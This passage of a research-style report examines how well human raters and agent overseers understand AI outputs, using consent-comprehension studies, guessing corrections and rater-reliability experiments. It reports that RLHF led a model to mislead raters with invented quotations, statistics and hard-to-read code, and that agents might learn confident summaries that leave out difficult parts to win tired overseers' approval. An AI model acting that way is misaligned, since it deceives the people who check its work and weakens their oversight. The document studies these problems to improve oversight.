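Someone who wants to test raters might hope to adapt a proven questionnaire, but there are few to choose from. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, reviewed 148 studies and judged their tests against a standard checklist for health questionnaires. The checklist covers reliability, meaning that a test gives consistent results, and validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Only 16 tests came with any evidence of both. Three had strong evidence, and each has a drawback:

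- The Digitised Informed Consent Comprehension Questionnaire has 26 questions, which an interviewer reads aloud in the person's own language. People can answer by pointing at symbols. Its developers tested it mainly among people with low literacy in a single country, The Gambia.
- The Participatory and Informed Consent measure involves no questions to the patient. A researcher listens to a recording of the recruitment conversation and scores both what the recruiter explained and what the patient seemed to understand. This takes 56 minutes per conversation.
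- The Process and Quality of Informed Consent tool is a checklist for observers, who mark parts of the conversation as done well, done poorly or not done. That sounds more like a test of the person explaining. Its developers tried it on scripted videos with volunteer actors.

Even the strong evidence is not entirely certain. Faisal and colleagues report over 90% agreement between the people who scored recordings with the second of these tools. But according to a follow-up paper, *Informed consent in randomised controlled trials*, the preliminary evaluation had shown that agreement needed to improve, so the researchers revised the tool and wrote a manual for it.

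The QuIC was the most widely used test in the review, probably because it takes only seven minutes. Faisal and colleagues rated the evidence for it as low, mostly because researchers had tested few of its properties, so the rating doesn't prove that the test works badly.

Experts do not always agree with the QuIC's answer key, which is another reason to be careful with the test. Its developers asked the clinicians who had obtained consent to take it as if they were fully informed patients. The 61 who replied averaged about 92 out of 100, but only 28 agreed that the main reason for running clinical trials is to improve the treatment of future patients, which the key counted as correct. The developers concluded that some clinicians shared their patients' misconceptions. A question that most specialists get "wrong" may also be a poor way to test patients. Either way, a company that writes a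 test for raters should first give it to independent experts, and rewrite or drop the questions on which they disagree.

Faisal and colleagues also found that researchers used the word "understanding" for everything from recalling facts to reasoning with them. They doubt that one universal test is possible and suggest a common core of topics, with extra questions for each setting. This would suit raters too, with core questions about the instructions and new ones for each type of task. Existing consent questions are of little use for raters because they ask about withdrawal and side effects, but raters' employers can learn from consent research how test formats distort scores.

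### Correcting for guesses

One of these distortions has a simple mathematical correction. On a question with k options, someone who knows nothing still has a 1/k chance of choosing the right one. If a share p of people know the answer and everyone else guesses, then the share who answer correctly will be:

observed = p + (1 − p)/k

Solving this for p gives:

p = (observed − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

If 70% of raters answer a four-option question correctly, then p = (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60, so about 60% knew the answer. The other 40% guessed, and a quarter of them (10% of all raters) guessed correctly. With a true-or-false question, the same 70% would mean that only 40% knew the answer. The correction reduces Chan and colleagues' 90% on factual questions to 80%.

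Raters who choose the better of two outputs are also answering a two-option question. If 73% of them pick the output with the gold label, the formula implies that 46% could tell which was better and 54% were guessing.

These results hold only under some strong assumptions:

- *People either know the answer or have no idea.* In reality, someone may be able to rule out two of the four options and guess between the others. They will be right half the time, not a quarter, so the formula will overstate how many people know the answer.
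- *People who don't know are equally likely to choose any option.* If a common misconception draws them to a wrong option, they will do worse than chance and the formula will understate how many people know the answer. For the eligibility question, it gives (0.35 − 0.50)/0.50 = −0.30. Since a negative share of people can't know something, the assumption must be false there.
- *Everyone answers.* If people may skip questions, those who know least may drop out of the count.

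The second assumption is the most doubtful for raters. When the wrong output is longer and more fluent than the right one, raters who can't judge the content will favor the wrong one instead of splitting evenly. A score below 50% on such pairs is useful because it shows that raters share a misconception and don't just lack information.

The formula also applies to groups and can't identify which individuals guessed. A test can guard against guessing by individuals if it makes passing by luck unlikely. If the pass mark is 7 out of 10, someone who guesses on every question has a 17% chance of passing a true-or-false test. With four options per question, the chance falls to about 0.4%. Open questions reduce it further, but somebody has to read and mark the answers.

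### A test for raters

A test that draws on all this would ask about the output the rater has just judged, require an inference, and check whether the rater catches mistakes. The made-up drug comparison from the previous section can serve as an example. A user takes drug X daily and wants to take drug Y for two weeks. The first answer wrongly says this is fine, and the second warns against it. Once the rater has chosen, and with both answers still on the screen, the test could ask these questions:

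| Question | What it tests | An answer that reveals a gap |
|---|---|---|
| What could happen to this user if they followed the first answer? | Whether the rater can explain the danger in their own words | "Nothing, the drugs act on different parts of the body." |
| If the user wanted only a single dose of Y, would the first answer still be dangerous? Why? | Whether the rater can apply the facts to a new case | "Yes, you should never mix medicines." |
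| What would you look up before trusting either answer? | Whether the rater can see what they don't know | "Nothing, the second one sounds careful." |

The second question tests understanding best. Neither answer mentions a single dose, so the rater can't copy the reply from the screen. A rater who just prefers caution would get it wrong, because one dose of Y makes little difference.

Questions that test a rater's understanding should come after the rating, because they hint at what matters. They can come first if the aim is to prevent bad ratings rather than measure how common they are. Faisal and colleagues found 12 studies that tested people before they consented, which gave the researchers a chance to correct misunderstandings in time. But a company can't assume that ratings made after such questions are typical of ratings made without them.

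Open questions are too slow to attach to every rating, so planted errors are useful. A planted error is a mistake that someone deliberately puts into an output to see whether the rater finds it. An expert makes one by changing a single essential point in a sound output and leaving the style alone. For instance, "one dose of Y is fine, but do not take it for several days" could become "one dose of Y is fine, and so is taking it for several days." Some raters see the original and others see the altered version, so any difference in how often the two groups approve must come from the error or from chance.

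Several details affect whether the results mean anything:

- The planted errors should resemble mistakes that experts have found in the model's real outputs, particularly those that earlier raters missed. Misspelled drug names would test proofreading.
- The sound versions are as important as the altered ones. Without them, a rater who rejects everything would get a perfect score.
- Ratings of altered outputs should stay out of the training data. Otherwise each missed error would teach the reward model to favour it.
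- Raters should know that some outputs contain planted errors, though not which ones. This is fairer to them, but it may make them more careful than usual and so flatter the results.

A rater may miss an error because they weren't paying attention rather than because they didn't understand. Tănase and colleagues put an attention check into their online questionnaire, and 22 of the 305 people who completed the questionnaire failed the check. One way to tell the two causes apart is to point to the altered sentence afterwards and ask whether it is right. A rater who sees the problem at once was probably careless, while one who still defends the sentence did not understand it. Only the second rater would benefit from more training on the subject.

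Reading time can also reveal unreliable ratings. Applied Clinical Trials describes a study in which parents spent about 14 minutes on a vaccine pamphlet of 18,117 words. That is almost 1,300 words a minute, so they can't have read all of it. Similarly, a rater who approves a long output in ten seconds has not understood it, though a longer reading time wouldn't prove understanding.

All of this extrapolates from patients to raters. We can reasonably expect raters who can explain an output and apply it to a new case to judge it better, but only an experiment with raters could confirm this.

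### What planted errors reveal

Suppose that 20% of a model's outputs are wrong. Tests with planted errors show that a rater approves 90% of sound outputs and 60% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the rater will then produce these results:

| | Sound outputs | Wrong outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 720 | 120 | 840 |
| Rejected | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of the 840 approved outputs, 120 are wrong, or about 14%. Without a rater, 20% would be wrong, so checking reduces the error rate by less than a third. Half of the rejected outputs are correct.

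In general, if w is the share of outputs that are wrong, s is the share of sound outputs that the rater approves, and f is the share of wrong outputs that the rater approves, then:

share of approved outputs that are wrong = w × f / (w × f + (1 − w) × s)

An accuracy score would hide how little this rater contributes. The rater correctly judges 720 sound outputs and 80 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 80%. Someone who approved all 1,000 outputs without reading them would also score 80%. Companies that score raters only by how often they match the gold label can't tell these two people apart, so they should report approval rates for sound and wrong outputs separately.

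Most of the possible improvement would come from lowering f, the rate of false approvals. If training halved f from 60% to 30%, the share of approved outputs that are wrong would fall from 14% to about 8%. If training instead got the rater to approve every sound output, the share would fall only to 13%.

The two approval rates also give a rough estimate of how much the rater understands. Assume, as in the correction for guessing, that the rater either fully understands an output or has no idea, and that they understand sound and wrong outputs equally often. The rater then approves all the sound outputs they understand and none of the wrong ones. They approve outputs they don't understand at the same rate, whether sound or wrong. The difference, s − f, is therefore the share of outputs the rater understands, which in this example is 90% − 60% = 30%. The rater doesn't understand the other 70%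 and approves about 86% of them.

This calculation separates understanding from the habit of saying yes. A stricter rater who approves 70% of sound outputs and 40% of wrong ones has the same 30-point difference, and so appears to understand just as much. About 12.5% of the outputs this second rater approves would be wrong, which is slightly better than the first rater, but the second would reject 240 sound outputs instead of 80. Telling raters to be tougher makes them more like the second rater without improving their understanding.

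Planted errors can't be used to estimate how many of the model's real outputs are wrong. That requires independently checking a sample of them. If 5% of all outputs were wrong, about 3% of the ones the first rater approved would be wrong, but if half were wrong, that figure would rise to 40%. The same rater can therefore look dependable on easy tasks, where few outputs are wrong, and useless on hard ones, without any change in ability.

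The estimate of f also depends on how many errors are planted and how hard they are to spot. Ten are too few to distinguish a rater who misses 60% of them from one who misses 40%. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the model's own, the true rate of false approvals will be higher than the test suggests. If that rate were 80% instead of 60%, about 18% of approved outputs would be wrong, barely fewer than if nobody had checked them.

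## How often raters and approvers misjudge AI output

Researchers can measure false approvals directly only if they know which outputs are wrong. In one such experiment, raters approved 30–47% of a model's wrong outputs before RLHF and 48–70% afterwards, though critics dispute what caused the increase. Other studies measure how often raters agree with each other or with themselves, or how closely people look at what they approve. A bad result on those measures doesn't always mean that the rater misunderstood something.

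### Wrong outputs that raters approved

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They used two tasks with gold labels. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program that had to pass a set of tests, 34 on average.

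The raters were better prepared than most. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept the 35 who did well enough in a training round. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students, all with Python experience. Raters earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. They had three minutes for each reading question and could see the passage while they answered. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases.

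| Task | What RLHF rewarded | False approvals before RLHF | False approvals after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Arguments that people had judged convincing on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Answers that people prefer in general | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's summary gives the increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, false approvals rose by 59% in the first row and 62% in the last, while the model's accuracy hardly improved.

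Raters put in about as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on reading questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds on average, up from 540). The overall error rate in the first row's experiment still rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which greater leniency alone would not explain. About half of the model's reading answers were correct, so approving more of everything would have added about as many correct judgments as mistakes.

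With two possible answers, a rater who guessed at random would approve half of the wrong ones. Before RLHF, raters on the reading task did only slightly better. Guessing can't explain false approval rates of 65% or 70%, so the arguments must have led raters towards the wrong answer.

The raters' comments suggest how this happened. Before RLHF, the model sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and raters found its invented quotations and statistics more convincing. In one programming example, the program the model wrote before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test a rater wrote. The one it wrote after RLHF passed only 26.8% but passed every test the rater tried. It was also harder to read, so the rater had to rely more on those tests.

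### A dispute about the training

Other researchers later examined the experiment's code and found that the reading task had given the model little chance to learn to answer correctly. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. The model in training received only the opening of the story, which the researchers estimated was too short to settle the answer in 86–89% of cases, so it had little way to raise its score except by being persuasive. The programming task had a milder version of this flaw, because the code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions.

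The critics then reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, which required a newer language model that could take in more text, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 50% to over 70%.

The critics also cut the stories short again while keeping the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often raters would have approved the answers that were still wrong.

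In reply, Wen and colleagues said they had limited the information deliberately, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article, and had never instructed the model to mislead anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They added that companies with less computing power often cut text short. This is a fair defense of the study as a test of weak supervision, but it is less convincing as a defense of the paper's claim to have used a standard RLHF procedure, since a developer would normally try to avoid training a model on questions it cannot answer.

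The dispute doesn't affect the human measurements. Trained raters with an incentive to be right did approve these wrong outputs at these rates, and the rates before RLHF don't depend on the disputed training. The programming result is also fairly sound, because the critics themselves doubted that the flaws they found in that part of the experiment explained most of the result. But we can't tell from the experiment how much ordinary RLHF increases false approvals.

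The faulty reward model was also much like a rater who approves an argument without reading the source. In a separate check, Wen and colleagues used the gold labels as the reward. Accuracy improved, and false approvals rose much less. It seems that a model learns to persuade when it is trained on judgments that don't separate convincing arguments from correct ones. This is a reason to care about raters' comprehension, even if the size of the effect is uncertain.

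### Raters who do not notice a swapped choice

Psychologists have found that people often fail to notice when an experimenter secretly replaces the option they chose, an effect called *choice blindness*. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether this happens when people rate AI outputs. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short responses. After some choices, a new page showed one response under a heading saying they had selected it, and asked why. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

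Raters reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). Wu used AI models to sort the written reasons by which response they described and checked the results by hand.

| Content of the written reason | Share of swaps | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the rater's choice | 9% | The rater noticed |
| Details from the response the rater had chosen | 34.5% | The rater remembered the choice but didn't read the page closely or didn't object |
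| Details from the response on the page | 21% | The rater read the page and either forgot the choice, trusted the heading or had no firm preference |
| Vague praise that fits either response | 35.5% | Nothing definite |

Poor memory can't explain the swaps in the second row, which make up more than a third of those that went unreported. A better explanation is that people trusted the page or were reluctant to contradict it. Nine people who never reported a swap described the trick afterwards in a questionnaire.

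The third row is more worrying. One rater had chosen an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the rejected answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the rater praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". This looks like poor comprehension, but the rater may only have been looking for something to praise in a choice they believed was theirs. Wu could have separated these explanations by showing both responses again and asking for a fresh choice, because a rater who chose the original again would have had a real preference all along.

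The 91% is therefore not an error rate for ratings, because a normal rating platform records the click without swapping anything and often keeps both responses on the screen. The result is more useful as a warning about comprehension tests. Raters' reasons for swapped choices were about as long as their other reasons and took about as long to write, so raters who are asked "Why did you choose this?" will give a plausible answer even about a response they rejected.

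### How much bad labels damage a reward model

In a second experiment, Wu took about 160,000 existing comparisons, randomly swapped the winner and loser in some of them, and trained reward models on the data. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse responses fell by half with 16% of the labels swapped for a small model, and with 33% swapped for a larger one. A developer would hardly have noticed this from the usual check, which is how often the reward model picks the response that people preferred in fresh comparisons. The small model's accuracy on this check fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of the labels swapped and 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

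The Bradley-Terry formula explains why. If a share p of raters prefers output A and a share q of the labels is swapped at random, then:

recorded share for A = (1 − q) × p + q × (1 − p)

Suppose 73% of raters prefer A, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. With 30% of labels swapped, A's recorded share is 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27, or about 59%. The gap shrinks to 0.37, but the reward model still ranks A first. Random swaps can't reverse the order until they affect more than half the labels.

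Rater errors do much more harm when they come from a shared misunderstanding. If 73 of every 100 raters would have chosen A, but 30 of them believe the same false claim in B and choose B instead, A's share drops to 43%, and the reward model learns to prefer B. The same number of bad labels would do little damage if they were scattered at random.

Wu's results also show that wrong labels affected the small reward model more when they were on close pairs. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the most similar scores changed 40% of the model's choices, compared with 23% for the 30% with the clearest winners. Raters who can't follow the material are presumably most likely to guess on close pairs, so they may mislabel the pairs where errors do the most harm.

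A reward model trained on bad labels can also appear to work. Wu had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses to each prompt. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, because such labels contain no information. But the reward model's own scores kept rising with the number of responses, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. The reward models were small, and Wu did not use them to train a language model, so the thresholds of 16% and 33% may not apply to commercial systems.

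### What expert raters agree on

Hiring experts does not remove the problem. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practicing lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, compared AI-written legal work on 30 realistic tasks. The researchers created better and worse versions by asking one model for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work. The lawyers preferred the supposedly better version in 66.9% of comparisons. When they scored each version separately against an expert's checklist, the supposedly better one came out ahead only 54.2% of the time.

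Nobody independently established that each "excellent" document was better than the "good" one, so these percentages are not accuracy scores. An AI judge chose the excellent version only 69 times out of 100, so some of the lawyers' choices that look like mistakes may have been correct.

A lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. Raters can also disagree without either being wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that most disagreements between raters come from causes such as unclear tasks and differences in style. An earlier version (2024) reports that raters' preferences diverged on over 30% of examples in the two datasets it examined, and that factors such as wordiness, complexity and vague prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. One rater may want a short answer and another a long one, even if both understand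 the material.

But length can also mislead people about substance. In Yang and colleagues' original comparisons, the excellent version was longer than the weaker one 99.3% of the time. To separate length from quality, they rewrote the weaker version to be longer and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge the pairs again. The excellent version's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7% across 300 comparisons.

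Yang and colleagues estimate how much of the original preference was due to length by assuming that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it. If Q is the advantage from everything except length and L is the advantage from being longer, then:

share of wins when longer = 50% + Q + L

share of wins when shorter = 50% + Q − L

The solution is L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the advantage. This estimate is imprecise, and the part not due to length could be from 6% to 57% of the advantage. Some of L may not be a mistake, since a longer legal analysis may cover more of the issues. But the lawyers did not judge by length alone. If they had always chosen the longer version, they would have picked the better one 99.3% of the time in the original comparisons, not 66.9%.

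Collecting more ratings helps only if raters are right more often than not. Yang and colleagues collected an average of 17 judgments for each combination of task and quality levels. If each rater independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the better document, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. If the chance is 43.7%, as it was when the weaker document was longer, the majority will be right only about 30% of the time, and adding raters will lower that percentage further.

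### Raters who contradict themselves

Researchers can also find unreliable ratings by checking whether a person rates similar items differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for cases where one person had rated two very similar items on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases in one dataset and 36% in the other.

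They also report that the typical rater in the first dataset was inconsistent more than half the time. This fits with the overall rate of 20% only if some raters with many similar items were very consistent, or if the calculation left out raters who never contradicted themselves, so the overall rate is the safer figure to use.

One person rated the same exchange, a user saying "Hello" and the AI offering to help, as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The exchange contains nothing to misunderstand, and the rater probably had no opinion about it, but the task required a number. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a *non-attitude*, a term from survey research for an answer given by someone who has no real opinion. They examined 44 cases in which the same person had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes and another 14 to preferences that people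 make up on the spot, depending on what they happen to notice.

Lack of knowledge may explain some of the other contradictions. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for ways to maximize the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the difference to the wording, but someone who knows little about reactors might recognize "ignoring alarms" as dangerous and think "maximize power output" is ordinary engineering. Asking the rater what the second plan would do to the reactor would have shown which explanation was right.

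These inconsistencies affect the results. In the dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of raters judged the material less harmful, scoring it about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

The new verdicts are not necessarily better, because there was no gold label for harm to check them against. The scale may also produce part of the pattern. Someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, just as the rater in the previous section who rejects everything looks good on planted errors. Consistency is therefore a poor test of understanding, since a rater who always mistakes length for quality can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong whenever the longer answer is worse.

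Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the raters' inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies also occur among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and type of content. Any particular rating could still be careless, because someone can pass an attention check and then skim the next item.

### What overseers approve

The evidence on overseers is less direct. Wu (not the author of the choice-blindness study), Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about their work with AI coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. These agents write code and take actions, such as running commands or reading files, often after asking for permission. An action can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

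The researchers asked how often people approved seven types of action without close review. Overall, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was 61% among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. How carefully someone reviews code is apparently a poor predictor of how carefully they review actions.

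Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving actions less carefully than others did, for six of the seven types of action.

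This resembles the difference between understanding and appreciation in consent research. A developer can know that agents sometimes run harmful commands without realizing that the command on the screen might be one. But there are more innocent explanations. Experienced developers may know which requests are routine, or may watch the agent as it works and stop it when something goes wrong, as more than half of those surveyed said they did.

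The 61% is also a generous measure, because it includes any developer who was relaxed about at least one of seven types of action. The shares for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Wu and colleagues relied on self-reports, and they stress that approving without close review is not necessarily a mistake. They didn't test anyone with a harmful action, so the survey doesn't measure the rate of false approvals.

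Half the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This is a more direct sign of poor comprehension. In addition, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

### Whether agents make oversight worse

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that poor oversight is largely a result of how agents are designed. The user has to finish a job and oversee the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for permission until people develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. They also get less practice at the work, so they become worse at noticing when the agent does it badly. Psychologists have worried about this kind of skill loss since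 at least 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as successes and train the agent on them, a tired overseer's quick approvals will reward whatever made approving easy, such as a confident summary that leaves out the difficult parts. The overseer would then also be acting as a rater, perhaps without knowing it. Wen and colleagues studied the same mechanism, but with paid ratings instead of approvals from everyday work.

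Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives people something to read, whereas an agent asks them to authorize an action, and because agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They agree that better explanations and records would help, but argue that a tired overseer won't read an explanation carefully either, and may trust the agent more just because it gave one.

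This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from people's accounts of their own experience. In the developer survey, those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were slightly more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand (a correlation of 0.22), but the survey can't show which came first. Developers who inspected a line-by-line list of changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. This fits the idea that people check more carefully when they have something concrete to check, but careful people may also be more likely to look at such lists.

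### Four causes of a bad rating

A rater can approve a wrong output because they lack the information, knowledge or time to judge it, or because they aren't paying attention. Each problem needs a different remedy. In the made-up drug comparison, a rater could approve the dangerous answer for any of these reasons.

| What is missing | What went wrong in the drug example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
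| Information | The rating page left out that the user wants Y for two weeks | Add the missing text and see whether ratings improve |
| Knowledge | The rater saw the whole question but couldn't tell that repeated doses are dangerous | Allow plenty of time and point to the key sentence. If the rater still approves, knowledge is probably missing |
| Time | The rater could have looked up the interaction but had only one minute | Allow more time and see whether raters use it and improve |
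| Attention | The rater had time and knew about the interaction but skimmed the question | Point to the key sentence and ask again |

These checks work best on separate, randomly chosen groups of raters, with one thing changed for each group, because a rater who sees an item a second time may do better regardless of what changed.

The reading task in Wen and colleagues' experiment is the clearest case of raters lacking time. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, or very roughly 3,750 words, so a rater would have had to read about 1,250 words a minute to finish one in three minutes. Lack of knowledge is an unlikely cause of the raters' errors, because the gold labels came from people who had answered the same questions about the same passages without a time limit. The raters also had all the information they needed, but the reward model didn't, which shows that the judgments used in training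 can lack information even when the people in a study have it.

A shortage of time is a less convincing explanation for the lawyers. They could spend up to 20 minutes on each comparison, but the median was under two. Yang and colleagues suggest that this speed may partly reflect shortcuts such as favoring the longer document. A higher time limit would probably change little, though a lawyer with other work waiting may be short of time regardless of the limit.

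Several of these causes probably affect overseers at once. A developer who approves unfamiliar code because rewriting it would take too long lacks both time and knowledge. One who clicks "allow" on the fortieth request of the day is more likely to be inattentive. If the request doesn't show which files a command will delete, even an alert expert lacks the information to judge it.

Raters' lack of time or skill matters more when an output is persuasive. Wen and colleagues gave raters the same time limits for outputs from before and after RLHF, but errors in the later outputs took more time and skill to find. A time limit or training course that was adequate for last year's model may therefore be inadequate for this year's, even if the raters are as capable as before.

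Some bad ratings have none of these causes and come instead from a bad question. The person who rated "Hello" three different ways had all the information, knowledge and time the task could require, and more attention would not have produced a meaningful score. The sensible remedy in such cases is to stop asking the question.

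## Making the material simpler

Some raters lack the time or knowledge to judge an output only because it is longer or harder to read than it needs to be. In those cases, rewriting the material may help more than training the rater. Consent researchers have tested rewritten forms since at least 1969, with mixed results. Their trials give some idea of which changes help and when too much has been cut.

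### Three lengths of the same form

*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) compared three forms for the same stroke-prevention trial. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used the longest one with real patients. To make the medium form, the researchers simplified the language, removed repetition, put the risks into tables and added timelines of clinic visits. The short form followed a template that the FDA had proposed in 2024 for a two-page summary. The researchers randomly assigned 334 US adults to read one form online as if they were patients considering the trial, then asked them 14 questions without letting them look back at the form.

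| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Knew the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomization | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Found the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |
| Wanted more about the study's procedures | 2.9% | 9.3% | 14.5% |

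The medium form clearly did best. The gap of 3.6 points between the long and short forms could easily be due to chance.

The long and medium forms differ in length, vocabulary, sentence structure and layout, so we can't tell which change produced the 13.6-point gain. The medium and short forms both use simple language, tables and timelines, and differ mainly in how much information they contain. The short form, which contains less, scored 10 points lower. This suggests that it left out too much, but it also followed a different template, so its order and emphasis may also have lowered the score.

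The medium form may have done better than the long one partly because it left less to remember, which matters less for raters. The result also calls for caution because Emanuel and colleagues wrote the medium form themselves, expected it to do better and did not register that prediction in advance. They report, too, that it did not raise comprehension among less educated and minority participants, though plain language is often meant to help people with less education most.

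A trial could separate length from reading level by also testing a long form in easy language and a short one in hard language. Alan Tait and colleagues at the University of Michigan did something like this in 2013, according to the trade newspaper American Medical News (*Research uncovers formula for enhancing informed consent*, 2013). They gave 640 parents of children awaiting surgery different versions of a consent form for a made-up painkiller trial. The odds that a parent understood the form were 75% lower if it was written for 12th-graders instead of 8th-graders, and 50% higher if it showed the risks in pictures. Parents also understood less when the form was a few pages longer.

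Changes in odds sound larger than the corresponding changes in percentages. If half the parents understood a form, the odds of understanding it would be 1 to 1. Cutting those odds by 75% would lower the share who understood to 20%, and raising them by 50% would increase it to 60%. Still, the results suggest that length and reading level both matter. Tait advised combining several improvements, because a single one does not always work.

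### A shorter form in a real trial

Those parents and Emanuel's readers were only imagining a decision. Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, tested a shorter form on people joining START, a real trial that compared early and deferred treatment for HIV. The researchers randomly assigned 77 clinics to use the standard form of 5,927 words and another 77 a concise one of 1,821 words. After signing, 4,229 people completed a survey.

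The share who understood randomization was 82.0% with the standard form and 80.2% with the concise one. After adjusting for differences between clinics, the concise form was 0.75 percentage points ahead, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 points behind to 5.2 points ahead. Grady and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat the concise form as no worse if they could rule out a deficit of 7.5 points, and this result met that criterion. But the interval also makes a gain of much more than 5 points unlikely. The median score on all the questions was 13 out of 16 for both forms.

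There are two likely reasons why the shorter form did not help:

- It was hardly any easier to read. The researchers cut more than two-thirds of the words, but the reading level fell only from grade 10.3 to grade 9.2, partly because sponsors and review committees worried about meeting the regulations.
- Staff also explained the trial in person, and nearly half the clinics usually spent an hour or more on this. A good explanation can make up for a bad form, and would reduce any difference between the two groups.

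Raters usually read alone, more like Emanuel's online readers than START's patients, so a rewrite might help them more than it helped those patients. START does suggest that text can be cut safely. Its shorter form kept every element that the regulations require, and removing thousands of other words did no measurable harm.

At clinics that always mailed the form before the visit, 86% of participants understood randomization, compared with 78% at the other clinics. The researchers did not assign clinics to mail the form, so better-run clinics may have been more likely to do it. Still, the gap suggests that someone who struggles with a long text may need more time to read it rather than a shorter version.

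### A large average gain and a low success rate

Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, reviewed randomized trials of 54 ways to improve consent, including 22 improved forms. They estimated an average gain of 1.73 standard deviations from the improved forms. If scores follow a normal curve, the average reader of an improved form would score higher than about 96% of the people who read the ordinary one. But only 9 of the 22 improved forms (41%) produced a statistically significant gain.

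Both figures can be correct because they describe different sets of results. Nishimura and colleagues could include only 11 trials of improved forms in the average because the others lacked the necessary published data. Most of the excluded trials had found no significant gain.

An average also depends on the size of each gain, while a success rate only counts the trials that passed a threshold. If four of ten trials show a gain of 4 standard deviations and the other six show 0.2, the simple average is 1.72, even though most of the trials showed only a small gain.

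In the review, the 21 improved forms with published scores had a median gain of 3 percentage points and a mean gain of 6. Five forms that gained between 13 and 22 points pulled up the mean. One of those five had not been simplified. The researchers had changed its question so that people had to opt out of the study instead of opting in.

Small trials make the success rate look worse than it is. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a trial with 100 people in each group has only about a 29% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points. Some of the 13 "failures" may therefore have been modest improvements.

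The trials in the average also differed too much for one number to describe them. Nishimura and colleagues estimate that 97% of the variation in their results reflects real differences between trials rather than chance. The average gain was 2.23 standard deviations in simulated studies but 0.57 in real ones, where the range of uncertainty included zero. The average gain was 2.6 when no member of the study team was present while people read the form, and 0.33 when one was. This difference fits the START result.

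Anyone planning to simplify material for raters should therefore expect a gain closer to 3 points than to 1.73 standard deviations, until a trial with raters shows otherwise.

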